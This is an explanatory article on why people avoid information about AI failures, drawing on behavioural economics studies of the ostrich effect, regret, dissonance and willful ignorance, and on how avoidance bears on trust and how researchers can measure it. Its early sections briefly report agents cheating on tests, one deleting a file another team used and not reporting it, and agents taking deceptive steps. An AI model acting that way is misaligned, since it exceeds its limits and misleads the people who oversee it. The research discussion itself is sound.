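# Motivated avoidance of information about AI failures and risks, and its effect on trust

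## What does it mean to avoid information about AI failures and risks?

Information avoidance is choosing not to learn, or to put off learning, something that one knows is available and could easily find out. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in patients who skip medical tests, investors who stop checking their accounts when markets fall, and managers who avoid hearing arguments against a decision they are leaning toward. People who use, buy, build or supervise artificial intelligence (AI) can likewise avoid evidence of where their systems fail. Few experiments have tested this directly, so conclusions about AI rely heavily on the older research.

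Suppose a software developer gives part of each day's work to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In December 2026, a colleague sends the developer a link to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public page where the AI safety company Gray Swan publishes how models behave on its tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that rates among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The developer never opens the link and keeps giving the agent work as usual.

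Cheating here covers both shortcuts that fool the scoring and actions that violate limits the agent should have respected. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A developer would presumably want to know about that. The figures are rough, since each variant of a scenario ran only five times. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, is 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size is too small to account for a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

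### When not looking counts as avoidance

In *Information Avoidance*, a review of work in economics and psychology, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) say that a person avoids information only if they know it is available and either have free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free. Most failures to look something up do not meet these conditions.

Avoidance differs from ignorance because people can only choose to avoid information they know exists. Without the colleague's link, the developer might never have heard of the tracker. But people can know that information exists without knowing what it is, as when a university teacher knows that the students' ratings are in but not whether they are good. People can also avoid information they already know. Someone who knows that a bank account is empty may still prefer not to see the balance. Golman and colleagues cite a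 matching pattern among investors, who were more likely to log in repeatedly over a weekend when the market was up, although the market was closed and they could learn nothing new from the later logins.

Cost is harder to settle, because nearly all information takes at least some time to get. If a patient skips an expensive test, the reason may be the price, a wish not to know, or both, and the price can serve as an excuse for the wish. Avoidance is clearest when people give something up to stay uninformed. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues review, Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. 5% would give up a $10 payment to avoid the result for the milder virus, and 16% would do so for the virus that most participants thought more serious.

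Economists call ignoring information to save effort rational inattention, and Golman and colleagues exclude it from their definition of information avoidance. This exclusion matters for AI because safety documents can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for its own model, lists more than fifteen headings in its table of contents, and a user who skips it to save time is not avoiding information in this sense. Saving effort is a less plausible reason for refusing to look at a single percentage, but even then the person may simply not be interested. Distinguishing avoidance from lack of interest requires tests designed for that purpose.

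Avoiding information is not good or bad by definition. A dieter may enjoy dessert more without knowing the calorie count, and an investor who does not check their portfolio when the market falls may avoid selling in a panic. Golman and colleagues count the comfort people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare. Whether avoidance does harm depends on what the person would have done with the information and who else bears the consequences.

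### The forms it takes

Golman and colleagues define avoidance broadly, as any behaviour or mental process that lets a person escape the conclusions an unbiased reading would lead to. This includes both physical avoidance, in which the person never obtains the information, and cognitive avoidance, in which the person receives the information but keeps it from changing a belief. Loewenstein observed in an interview for the American Economic Association that even a listener strapped into a chair can decline to pay attention, or discount what the speaker says. The experiments behind the list of forms all come from outside AI, and the AI examples here are illustrations.

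The developer who leaves the tracker unopened is practising physical avoidance, and so is a loan officer who declines an explanation of which factors led an AI system to a particular output. Eil and Rao gave subjects an IQ test, or had other subjects rate their looks, and then gave them a partial result that hinted at the final one. Subjects whose hint was worse than they expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to get it. However, a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV suggests that people don't always miss information because they are avoiding it. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result, but only 23% of them gave fear of the result as the reason. That is about 4% of everyone who took the test, though some may have been unwilling to admit to fear.

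Inattention means ignoring information after opening the page that contains it. A user of one of Google's newer Gemini 4 models might dwell on the tracker's results for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) and scroll past the results for cheating. Faisal puts those models among the strongest on prompt injection, but they did less well on cheating. Brock and Balloun observed something similar in 1967. They played speeches through static that listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one affirming it, and nonsmokers did the opposite.

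In biased interpretation, the person reads the bad figure and explains it away. Our developer might decide that 62.8% only shows how artificial the scenarios are, yet accept a flattering score from the same company without question. Doubts about a benchmark can be sound, but they indicate bias when they arise only in response to bad news. Babcock and colleagues had people read the papers of a court case and predict the judge's ruling, and paid them for accuracy. Those who learned which side they would represent before reading made far more slanted predictions than those who learned it afterwards.

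People can avoid information by forgetting it, without disputing the evidence. Shu and Gino found that participants who had cheated on a task later recalled fewer items from a moral code they had read, even when accurate recall earned them money. People can also choose reminders that bring back mostly pleasant events. A team does this when it saves its AI agent's best work to show visitors but keeps no log of the agent's mistakes.

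Self-handicapping differs from the other forms of avoidance because it keeps clear information from being produced in the first place. Berglas and Jones gave some students test questions that had no solution, told them they had done well, and announced a second test. When offered a choice of drugs before the second test, these students were more likely than others to pick the one that would impair their performance. A bad score would then be weak evidence about their ability. Golman and colleagues describe the tactic as a way for people to avoid learning about themselves, so applying it to AI extends the idea slightly. It fits best when testing the system also tests a person's own judgement, as when a manager who pushed for an AI agent pilots it only on tasks too easy to go wrong.

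### What there is to avoid, and who might avoid it

The most immediate information a user can avoid is about a mistake in a single output, such as a wrong figure in a summary. The user can often find such a mistake by opening the original document. Bias is harder to see. A single rejected job application doesn't reveal it, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

With measured failure rates, readers don't have to make that comparison themselves. Gray Swan and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, are two free sources. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and presents the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

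Incident records describe what happened in particular cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a searchable collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. The collectors label these as reports, not verified events. A language model sorted them by harm, rating 40.7% negligible and 3.4% severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception by the agent. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

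Large-scale dangers are the furthest from daily work. OpenAI assesses its models for biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and publishes the assessments. Someone who reads them learns little about whether to accept a chatbot's next answer, but may learn a good deal about how people could misuse the technology.

The consequences of avoiding information depend on who avoids it. An ordinary user who does not check an AI system's recipe mostly risks a bad meal. A doctor or lawyer who does not check an AI system's advice passes the risk on to a patient or client, much as a person who avoids an HIV test may pass on the virus. Managers choose systems for a whole staff, and Golman and colleagues cite several studies in which managers avoided arguments against their preliminary decisions.

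Developers are unusual in that they can prevent a finding from existing by not running the test. Tests take money and time, so the condition about cost is hard to apply to developers. A developer counts as avoiding information only if its staff would have skipped the test even if it had been free, and outsiders can rarely establish that.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether avoidance keeps trust in AI too high depends on which meaning of "trust" is used. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, separates qualities of the system from attitudes and actions of the person. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trust in the system, such as accuracy and safety, whether or not anyone notices them. Trust is a person's expectation that the system will perform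 well and do no harm. Reliance is acting on what the system says or does.

Some philosophers object that it is confused to talk about trusting AI. They argue that genuine trust involves good will or commitment from the trusted party, and a computer program has neither, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers conclude. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say the same of the moon. People's actual expectations of AI are what matter for studying how they handle bad news about it.

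People sometimes report trusting a system but do not use it. They can also rely on a system without trusting it much. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much in response to either. The developer's daily use of the agent is therefore weak evidence of trust, because it could equally reflect a deadline or an employer's instructions.

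Trust can also differ from trustworthiness, because people judge how good a system is from whatever cues they have. Evidence of failures is one way a system's real qualities can influence that judgment. Someone who avoids this evidence still forms an opinion, but bases it on other cues, such as a fluent style, a familiar brand, or the last few jobs that seemed to go well.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. If a developer using GPT-6.2 Astra and a developer using Gemini 3.8 Flash are equally confident that their agents will not cheat, at least one of them is badly calibrated. Calibration also has to be specific to the task, because a model can do well on one of the tracker's tests and badly on another. Trust can be too low as well as too high. For example, someone who avoids good news about a system they dislike would trust it too little.

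Automation bias, the habit of following a machine instead of checking for oneself, can also lead a person to rely on a machine more than its record warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Everett and colleagues report that AI recommendations increased both kinds of error in simulated flight tasks, and suggest that people felt less accountable when they could assign responsibility to the machine. A pilot who misses a warning this way may not want to stay uninformed and might look at once if a colleague pointed to the dial, whereas a pilot who is avoiding the information would see the colleague pointing and look elsewhere. An observer may find the two hard to tell apart, and the same person can do both.

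Self-interest may play a part as well as habit. Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is partly strategic, so the same person may trust the same system more or less depending on what they want from it. People are less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it. They are also more willing to cheat in a die-rolling task when they can delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. The reviewers say this idea has received less attention than their other principles, and the experiments measured judgements and conduct, not whether people refused to look at evidence. Still, the experiments suggest that a person's opinion of an AI system can serve their interests, which would give them a reason to protect that opinion from unwelcome evidence.

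## Why would someone prefer not to know?

In the standard economic theory of decisions, free information cannot make a rational person worse off on average. Someone who learns a fact can always ignore it, so at worst the fact is useless. If they do change their decision, it is because they now expect a different choice to turn out better.

Suppose someone has written a report with an AI system and filed it. They are 90% sure that the AI's work is sound. Finding and correcting an error would be worth 50 units to them, and the time spent checking is worth 1 unit. With a 10% chance of an error, checking has a practical value of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units, so according to the standard theory, they should check.

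### When a belief is worth something in itself

People enjoy some beliefs and suffer from others, whether or not they act on them. Economists call this satisfaction or distress belief-based utility. Because of it, people may avoid information they expect to find distressing, even when it is free. The standard theory leaves this out and treats information as valuable only when it improves decisions.

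Let p be the probability, in the person's own mind, that the AI's work is sound, and let v(p) be the satisfaction of holding that belief. Someone who does not check keeps v(p). Someone who checks ends up certain, either with v(1) because the work is sound or with v(0) because it is not. On average, then, full disclosure costs

v(p) − [p·v(1) + (1 − p)·v(0)].

Suppose that v(1) = 10, v(0) = −90 and v(0.9) = 8, so that being 90% sure feels almost as good as being certain. The part in brackets is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, so checking lowers expected peace of mind from 8 to 0. There is a 90% chance that peace of mind rises by 2, to 10, and a 10% chance that it falls by 98, to −90. The expected loss of 8 is greater than the practical value of 4, so the person does not check.

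Higher stakes can reverse the decision. If correcting an error is worth 100, the practical value of checking is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, and the person checks. With these numbers, the decision changes when a correction is worth 90.

Whether disclosure lowers satisfaction on average depends on the shape of v, not just on how much bad news hurts. It does when v is concave, meaning that each extra bit of confidence adds less satisfaction than the one before. If v were a straight line between the same two endpoints, v(0.9) would be 0. Discovering an error would feel exactly as bad, but the relief of good news would make up for it on average. Someone with a convex v, who gets most of their satisfaction from the last step to certainty, would even pay to find out.

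The first decision would be the same even if the check took no time. Its practical value would rise from 4 to 5, which is still less than 8, so the person is avoiding the information rather than saving time.

### Hope and anxiety

The formula explains why someone in doubt might not look, but not whether a warning sign makes them more or less willing to look. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, studied that question in investors. Optimism maintenance (avoiding or discounting information to keep a hopeful expectation) and anxiety about having the worst confirmed both give people a reason to look away when the signs are bad.

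In their model, an investor hears whether the stock market has risen or fallen, then decides whether to look up their own account now or find out later. Looking makes the investor feel the news more strongly, whether it is good or bad. It also speeds up adjustment. An investor who has seen a loss starts to get used to the smaller sum, while one who has not looked still compares everything with the old sum and feels part of the loss later.

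For an investor who doesn't mind risk, the benefit of looking now is proportional to (α − θ) × n, where n is the gain or loss the investor expects from the market news, α is the extra impact that looking gives the news, and θ is the share of the change that an investor who doesn't look has yet to get used to. If α is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, an expected loss of 10 hurts by 15 if the investor looks. If they don't look, it hurts by 10 now and 2 later, for a total of 12. An expected gain of 10 likewise brings 15 if they look and 12 if they don't. The investor therefore checks when the market is rising but not when it is falling. If θ were larger than α, they would instead check when the market is falling, to get the bad news over with.

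The login records fit the first pattern. Karlsson and colleagues obtained daily login totals from the Swedish Premium Pension Authority for 2002 to 2004 and from the American investment company Vanguard for 2006 to mid-2008. They compared each day's stock index with its average over the previous four days. In Sweden, a return one percentage point higher was associated with 120 to 140 more look-ups, compared with a daily average of 9,761. At Vanguard, it was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, compared with a daily average of about 417,000. The Swedish effect was small, and it was only weakly significant in one of the two statistical models.

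A desire to trade does not seem to explain why investors log in more when prices rise. In the Swedish data, the researchers could separate look-ups from portfolio changes, and they found that look-ups rose and fell with the index even after controlling for trading (a correlation of 0.35). Trading had almost no relationship with the index after controlling for look-ups (0.04). An investor who looked only for practical reasons would also want to look after a sharp fall, when there may be more to decide.

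In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) later found that investors' daily logins dropped by 9.5% after market declines. This ostrich effect is a common response to bad signs, but some groups of investors log in more after a day of losses, even on weekends, when they cannot trade.

People sometimes look at information for reasons other than learning. Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their stocks. The function v(p) can't capture this, because p stays the same when someone rereads old news.

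The prediction for AI users is that a warning sign will make some of them less willing to look at information about how well the system works. Someone who notices two odd figures in an AI-written summary would become less likely to open the original document, even though checking it has become more useful. After a run of good results, the same person would happily look at a page of the system's test scores. The effect should be stronger in people who could not do their job without the system, since they have more reason to hope it works.

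The prediction is based on data from investors, who could not influence the markets they were watching. AI users can often correct a mistake they find, so looking has more practical value for them, which may outweigh the anxiety. The investor data are therefore better evidence that anxiety can lead people to avoid information than of how often it would do so among AI users.

### Regret

People may also turn down information because they expect to regret learning it. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose that people compare the worst regret they could feel after finding out with the worst they could feel after staying ignorant, and choose the option with the smaller regret.

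In the example of the filed report, suppose the work is sound. Checking would have added 2 in peace of mind and taken away 1 in time, so a person who did not check has a regret of 1. If there is an error, checking gains 50 from the correction but takes away 98 in peace of mind and 1 in time, so a person who checked has a regret of 49. The person therefore leaves the report unchecked to avoid the larger possible regret. This rule considers only the worst regret each choice could bring and ignores probabilities, so the person would make the same choice even if they were 99% sure the work was sound.

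To find out how common such choices are, the researchers had interviewers visit 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to represent each country, and ask ten questions about what they would want to know. Among the Germans, 89.5% did not want to know when their partner would die, and 86.5% of those asked to imagine being newly married did not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Smaller shares did not want to know happier things, such as the sex of an unborn child (40.3%). Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything.

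These figures show that many people say they would rather not know, but the evidence that they want to avoid regret is indirect. The theory implies that people who avoid risk should also avoid information. Someone who takes a sure payment instead of a gamble usually never learns how the gamble would have turned out, so they have nothing to regret. Respondents who preferred a sure gain to a gamble chose ignorance more often, by an average of 4 percentage points. People who bought optional insurance, such as life insurance, chose ignorance more often in 33 of 40 comparisons. These differences are small, and the researchers did not ask anyone how much regret they expected. Dread of death and divorce, without any fear of regret, could also explain most of the answers.

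Experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues, which Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero review, test regret more directly. When participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, 70% chose the safer one if they would hear only its outcome, and 60% chose the riskier one if they would hear only that one's outcome. Many people seem to have chosen so that they would not find out what they had missed.

This leads to the prediction that people who picked an AI system will be especially reluctant to see it compared with the ones they turned down. A developer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash to run an agent would find a tracker that lists 20 models side by side more unwelcome than a report on that model alone. A developer whose employer made the choice should mind the tracker less.

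The theory also predicts that people will avoid information more as the event gets closer. In the surveys, 87.3% of people aged 18 to 35 did not want to know when their partner would die, compared with 92.3% of those over 50. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so age itself could explain the difference. If closeness matters, a team about to launch an AI product would be less willing to look at new test results than it was months earlier.

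The rates of refusal probably don't carry over to AI errors. Knowing when a partner will die could help someone plan, but it would not prevent the death. A user who finds an error in an AI system's work can usually fix it, so the share of users who refuse to look is probably far below 90%.

### Dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct. A manager who has recommended an AI system to their whole department faces such a clash on learning that the system invents figures. The manager can resolve it by withdrawing the recommendation, but it is easier not to read about the invented figures.

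Regret and dissonance both give people a reason to protect a past choice, but dissonance also gives them a reason to seek out praise for what they chose. In a 1957 study that Karlsson and colleagues cite, Ehrlich and colleagues found that new car owners paid more attention to advertisements for the model they had bought than for models they had considered and rejected. Some later studies of such selective exposure had mixed results, though Karlsson and colleagues regard the more recent evidence as quite strong.

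Even so, choosing to read good news is different from refusing bad news. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out that participants in these experiments do search for information, but in a biased way. The car owners may simply have enjoyed looking at pictures of their car, as investors enjoy looking at their winning stocks.

One of the survey questions in Germany and Spain comes closer to a refusal. It asked people to imagine that they had bought a blue sapphire for 2,000 euros on holiday in Sri Lanka. At home, a 50-euro test would show whether the stone was genuine, but they could not return it or complain. Of those asked, 48.6% in Germany and 54.3% in Spain said they would not have it tested. The researchers included the question partly because it might reveal people avoiding dissonance. But a buyer with no feelings about the purchase would also have a good reason to refuse, since the test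 costs money and the result would have little practical use.

If dissonance leads people to avoid information about AI failures, buyers should avoid it more after a purchase than before. A company comparing systems has good reason to read about their failures. Once it has signed a contract, the people who argued for the winning system should be more likely than colleagues who had no say to read success stories about it and skip the failure reports. Researchers could test for this change by offering the same failure report to some buyers before they commit and to others afterwards. If both groups open it equally often, dissonance probably has little effect.

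### Keeping an excuse

Besides protecting their feelings about their own affairs, people may avoid learning how an action harms someone else so that they can keep benefiting from it. This is called willful ignorance. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on it.

Each participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6, and option B, which paid $5. In one version of the game, A gave another person $1 and B gave that person $5, so choosing B cost the participant $1 and gave the other person $4 more. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose B.

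Other participants saw their own payments but not the other person's. They knew a coin flip had decided whether they were in the version above or one in which the other person's payments were swapped, so that A was best for both. They could find out which by clicking a button, for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of research using this game, reports that 44% chose without finding out. In the version where A hurt the other person, only 37% now chose B. Everyone in that version who had stayed ignorant took the $6.

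People who wanted a fair result for its own sake would have clicked to see the other person's payment. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many of those who behaved fairly in the open version did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Hiding the payments gave them what the researchers call moral wiggle room, because they could take the extra dollar without seeing themselves as someone who had knowingly cost another person four dollars.

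A click takes a little effort, and not clicking may feel less blameworthy than actively choosing ignorance. Larson and Capra (2009) removed both differences in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original experiment. They gave participants two paper folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that did not. Participants had to open one, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen which. Still, 53% chose not to know. Fair choices fell from 78% with open payments to 22% with hidden ones, although only 54 students took part and half of them made no choice that affected anyone's pay.

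*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, supports the finding with a larger sample. In it, 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people were given the information. Vu and colleagues regard the evidence as consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a good opinion of themselves.

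The share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. People were less likely to avoid the information when it was cheaper to get or when being fair cost them less, as the excuse theory predicts. They avoided it more under time pressure. Screen layout and small changes in wording also made a difference, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Some participants probably stayed ignorant because they weren't paying attention.

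AI systems put many people in a similar position. A recruiter who uses an AI system to sort job applications saves hours, but any bias in it harms applicants the recruiter never meets. The prediction is that some recruiters will keep using the system without opening a free bias audit, even though they would stop if shown the results. The same recruiters should be willing to read about faults that only waste their own time. Chan's experiment on AI-assisted loan decisions tests a similar situation.

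Willful ignorance also changes the calculation in the first example, where correcting an error was worth 50 to the person who filed the report. If a client would bear nearly all the damage, that person might value a correction at only 10, and the practical value of checking would be 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Even a slight loss of peace of mind would then be enough to stop them from checking.

### When not knowing is a sensible choice

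Hertwig and Engel argue in *Homo Ignorans* (2016) that people can have good reasons to choose not to know. Not knowing can spare them painful emotions and regret, keep a surprise intact, protect their performance from discouraging news, give them an advantage over others, help them judge fairly, or keep information manageable. Only some of these reasons apply to the failures of a tool.

Avoiding information to spare oneself pain makes most sense when nothing can be done about it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero give the example of James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn whether he carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. With AI failures, something can almost always be done. Even if it is too late to correct a report, an author who learns of the error knows what to check next time. A worker in the middle of an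 urgent task might reasonably put off reading about the system's faults until the evening, but the urgency wouldn't justify a longer delay.

The pleasure of a surprise explains little about why people avoid information about AI failures. Parents may enjoy waiting to learn the sex of their child, but nobody looks forward to learning from an angry client that an AI system made up a quotation.

Fairness is a good reason to hide some information, though not information about failures. Courts often keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, and a company testing several AI systems might hide from its graders which system produced each answer. A grader is more likely to notice an answer's flaws without knowing that it came from the company's favourite system.

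The case for limiting how much one reads is much stronger, and it is sensible to rely on a short summary from a trustworthy tester. But saving effort is different from avoiding information, so it does not justify refusing to see a single number that is free and relevant.

Someone may prefer not to know about an AI system's failures because ignorance gives them an advantage. A pedestrian who stares at a phone forces everyone else to step aside, and a manager who never opened an audit can say later that they did not know. Such ignorance may well be a rational choice for the manager, but that does not justify it, because it shifts the burden to others.

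That leaves the person who has only their own peace of mind to protect. Karlsson and colleagues consider it fully rational for people to avoid painful news, provided they correctly predict how it would make them feel. If the report's author expects an error to feel like −90 but would soon get over it, so that it really felt like −40, checking would reduce their peace of mind by 8 − (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40)) = 3. Because checking has a practical value of 4, not checking would be a mistake even on the author's own terms.

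People also use AI systems repeatedly. Suppose the error comes from a fault that will also spoil the next report, and finding it once would let the author correct both. Finding it is then worth 100 instead of 50, which justifies checking even with the full emotional burden of 8. An author who thinks about one report at a time could decide each time not to check, and keep filing reports with the same fault.

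## How can avoidance be told apart from inattention?

The author who keeps filing unchecked reports may be protecting their peace of mind. They may also be saving effort, trusting an AI system that has done well so far, or not thinking about checking at all. A colleague would see the same behavior in every case, because the author never opens the source document.

People can skip a check without wanting to stay ignorant. If q is the chance of an error, V the value of correcting it and c the time and effort of checking, then the practical value of checking is q × V − c. For the filed report this came to 4. If the report cites forty documents and going through them raises c to 6, the value falls to 0.1 × 50 − 6 = −1. The author is then better off not checking, and skipping the check for that reason is rational inattention rather than avoidance.

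Trust has a similar effect by lowering q, the author's estimate of the chance of an error. If an author puts q at 1%, even a quick check has an expected value of 0.01 × 50 − 1 = −0.5, so the author skips it. If the true chance is 10%, this author trusts the system too much but has not avoided information.

### Asking people whether they want to know

The Information Avoidance Scale, which Howell and Shepperd published in 2016, has eight statements that researchers can adapt to any topic. In the health version, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I would rather not know information about my health." Agreeing with other statements, such as one about wanting to know even if the information is upsetting, indicates less avoidance. A version for AI could replace "my health" with "the mistakes my AI system makes."

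In the master's thesis *Information Avoidance: An Interchangeable Mechanism of Self-Protection*, which Howell supervised, Meese (2022) tested whether the scale predicts what people do. Participants took an online test of their risk for a disease and then chose whether to see the result. In the largest sample, of 1,144 adults, 15% declined. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of declining by 2.3. The effort of getting the result is unlikely to explain much of this, because participants had already taken the test and the survey would have displayed the result at the end.

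*Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the Information Preferences Scale, which describes particular situations because people who don't like to think of themselves as avoiders may still find reasons to avoid information in a specific case. One of its 13 questions asks people to imagine that ten years ago they chose between two funds for their retirement savings, and whether they would want to know how much they would have now if they had chosen the other one. In three studies, between 38% and 51% of respondents said they probably or definitely would not. An equivalent question for AI would ask a buyer whether they want to know how well the system they rejected would have done.

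Ho and colleagues also wrote five questions about work. The one about AI asks whether people would want to know whether automation puts their job at risk in the next ten years. Only about 15% did not want to know, the lowest share of the five. But this risk comes from AI working well, so the answer is a poor guide to how people would treat news of its failures.

Scores on this scale are fairly stable. When 500 people answered the questions twice, four weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.64. The scale also seems to measure more than laziness, since wanting information correlated only weakly (0.21) with enjoying effortful thinking.

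To test whether the scale predicted real choices, Ho and colleagues offered 1,430 people links to websites on topics such as burnout, pay gaps and climate change. Each person chose twice, two weeks apart, and filled in the questionnaires on only one of those occasions. People who scored one point higher on the four-point scale were 12 percentage points more likely to ask for the information. The Howell and Shepperd scale did not predict these choices.

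Meese's results show that the older scale can predict a choice when the questions and the choice concern the same topic and come in the same session. This is a weaker test, since people may try to be consistent with answers they have just given. Meese's participants could also see a personal result without leaving the survey, while those in the other study had to visit a website, which gave busy people a reason to decline whatever their score.

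Even the newer scale, which includes questions about money, did not predict who would want to use a retirement savings calculator. A general score therefore may not identify who avoids news about AI failures. Researchers would need to add questions about AI to the scale and check the answers against real choices.

### Watching what people do

The most direct measure is to offer people information and count how many decline it. This doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit, but it reveals little about why they decline. In the study with the website links, between 37% and 87% of people declined, depending on the topic and the round. When the same researchers asked people to imagine such choices, only about a third of the answers were refusals.

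Some of those refusals probably weren't avoidance. The participants were online workers who earned as little as 20 cents for a survey, so many presumably wanted to move on to the next paid task. The share who declined also fell by 16 to 28 percentage points on every topic between the first round and the second, and a stable wish not to know would not change that much in two weeks.

Attaching a price to the choice gives better evidence of motive. A person who pays to see information wants it, and a person who won't pay anything may just be indifferent. Someone who gives up money to stay uninformed cannot be saving effort or failing to notice the offer, so the participants who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes test result are clear cases of avoidance. But the method misses anyone whose wish not to know is weaker than the price. If a manager would skip a free error report but open it for a $5 voucher,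 a test that offered the voucher would count the manager as someone who wants to know.

Records of clicks and reading time capture behaviour in ordinary work, often over long periods. For example, a company could log which employees open the monthly error report for its AI system. But these records show only what was on the screen. An employee who spent ten seconds on a page may have read it quickly or closed it at the first bad figure, and one who had it open for ten minutes may have been away from their desk.

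A click also doesn't show whether the information changed anyone's mind. Among people in Meese's largest sample who looked at their result, those who scored higher on the avoidance scale were more likely to dismiss it as distorted or misleading. The correlation was weak (0.18), but it suggests that some people who open an error report still don't let it affect them.

### Designs that isolate a motive

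To find out why people don't look, researchers can change one feature of the situation and see whether more people look. The explanations make different predictions:

| Change in the situation | Protecting a belief | Saving effort | Trusting the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking takes no extra time | May still decline | Looks | Has no reason to decline |
| Neutral content replaces sensitive content | Looks more | No change | No change |
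| A warning sign appears | May look less | Looks more | Looks more |
| Accuracy earns more money | Looks more | Looks more | Looks more |

People may decline information just to save time. An experimenter can remove this incentive by making everyone wait, say, thirty seconds before continuing, whether or not they open the information. Reading still takes some effort, so the design works best when the information is a single number or a short sentence.

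Researchers can control for the remaining effort of reading by replacing the sensitive content with neutral content. In an experiment like Chan's on AI-assisted loan decisions, an explanation might reveal that an applicant's gender counted against them. A neutral version of the same length would list only factors such as income and debt. If people open the neutral version more often, the effort of reading cannot explain why they refuse the sensitive one more. However, the two versions must be equally useful for the decision, or people may prefer one for practical reasons.

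Paying people for accuracy is not a decisive test, because it gives everyone a reason to look, and even a person protecting a belief will check once the stakes are high enough. Experimenters can still use payments to measure how strong the motive to avoid is, by finding the point at which people start to look. The filed report's author checks only when V is above 90. If the content were neutral, the author would have no peace of mind to lose and would check whenever V was above 10. Multiplying the difference of 80 by the 10% chance of an error gives 8, which is the value of the peace of mind the author loses by checking.

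Comparing responses to good and bad news is more revealing because inattention and avoidance predict opposite behaviour. A warning sign suggests that an error is more likely, which gives someone who was saving effort more reason to look, but someone protecting a belief may become less willing to. This is why the investors' login records were persuasive. With AI, the experimenter would also have to ensure that participants keep using the system after the warning, because a person who has decided to drop it no longer needs to know how often it fails.

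Some experiments let one group choose whether to see information and show it to another group regardless. Measuring the effects of avoidance requires this comparison because people who choose to know may differ from those who don't. An AI developer could show error rates to half its users and offer the rest the option to see them. If the users with a choice ended up trusting the system more, the option not to look would have caused the difference, but those who didn't look might still have been lazy rather than avoiding the information.

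Meese ran a small study of this kind in 2021. Participants answered questions that supposedly measured their risk of spreading COVID-19, and everyone who received a result was told their risk was moderately high. Of the 118 people who could choose whether to see their result, seven declined. The 120 people who had no choice rated the result as less believable and more irritating, averaging 2.76 on a five-point scale of dismissal, compared with 2.46 for those who chose to see it.

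Meese takes this as a sign that people who cannot avoid bad news dismiss it instead. But the seven people who did not see the result are too few to account for the whole difference. Even if all seven had seen it and given it the harshest possible rating of 5, the average for the group with a choice would have risen only to 2.61, so at least half of the gap must have another cause. People may accept information more readily when they have asked for it.

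### How much ignorance remains without a selfish reason

Willful ignorance is an important test case because researchers have often taken it as a sign that people want an excuse. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of the economic literature, lists information avoidance among the effects of wanting to protect one's self-image. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) reports six studies, with 6,421 participants, that measured how much of this avoidance is explained by image concerns.

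Participants played a game by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which they could take the larger payment for themselves without finding out whether it harmed someone else. Most played online for a tenth of the original amounts, so option A paid them 60 cents and option B paid 50 cents. Between 62% and 73% chose without finding out about the harm.

In the control version, the 60 or 50 cents went to a third person, so the person deciding had nothing to gain from either option and no selfishness to hide. Someone who wanted to appear fair could look and then choose the fairer option without losing money. Everything else stayed the same, including the information and the way to reveal it. Yet 41% to 56% of people still chose without looking, though nearly all of them should have looked if people had stayed ignorant only to have an excuse.

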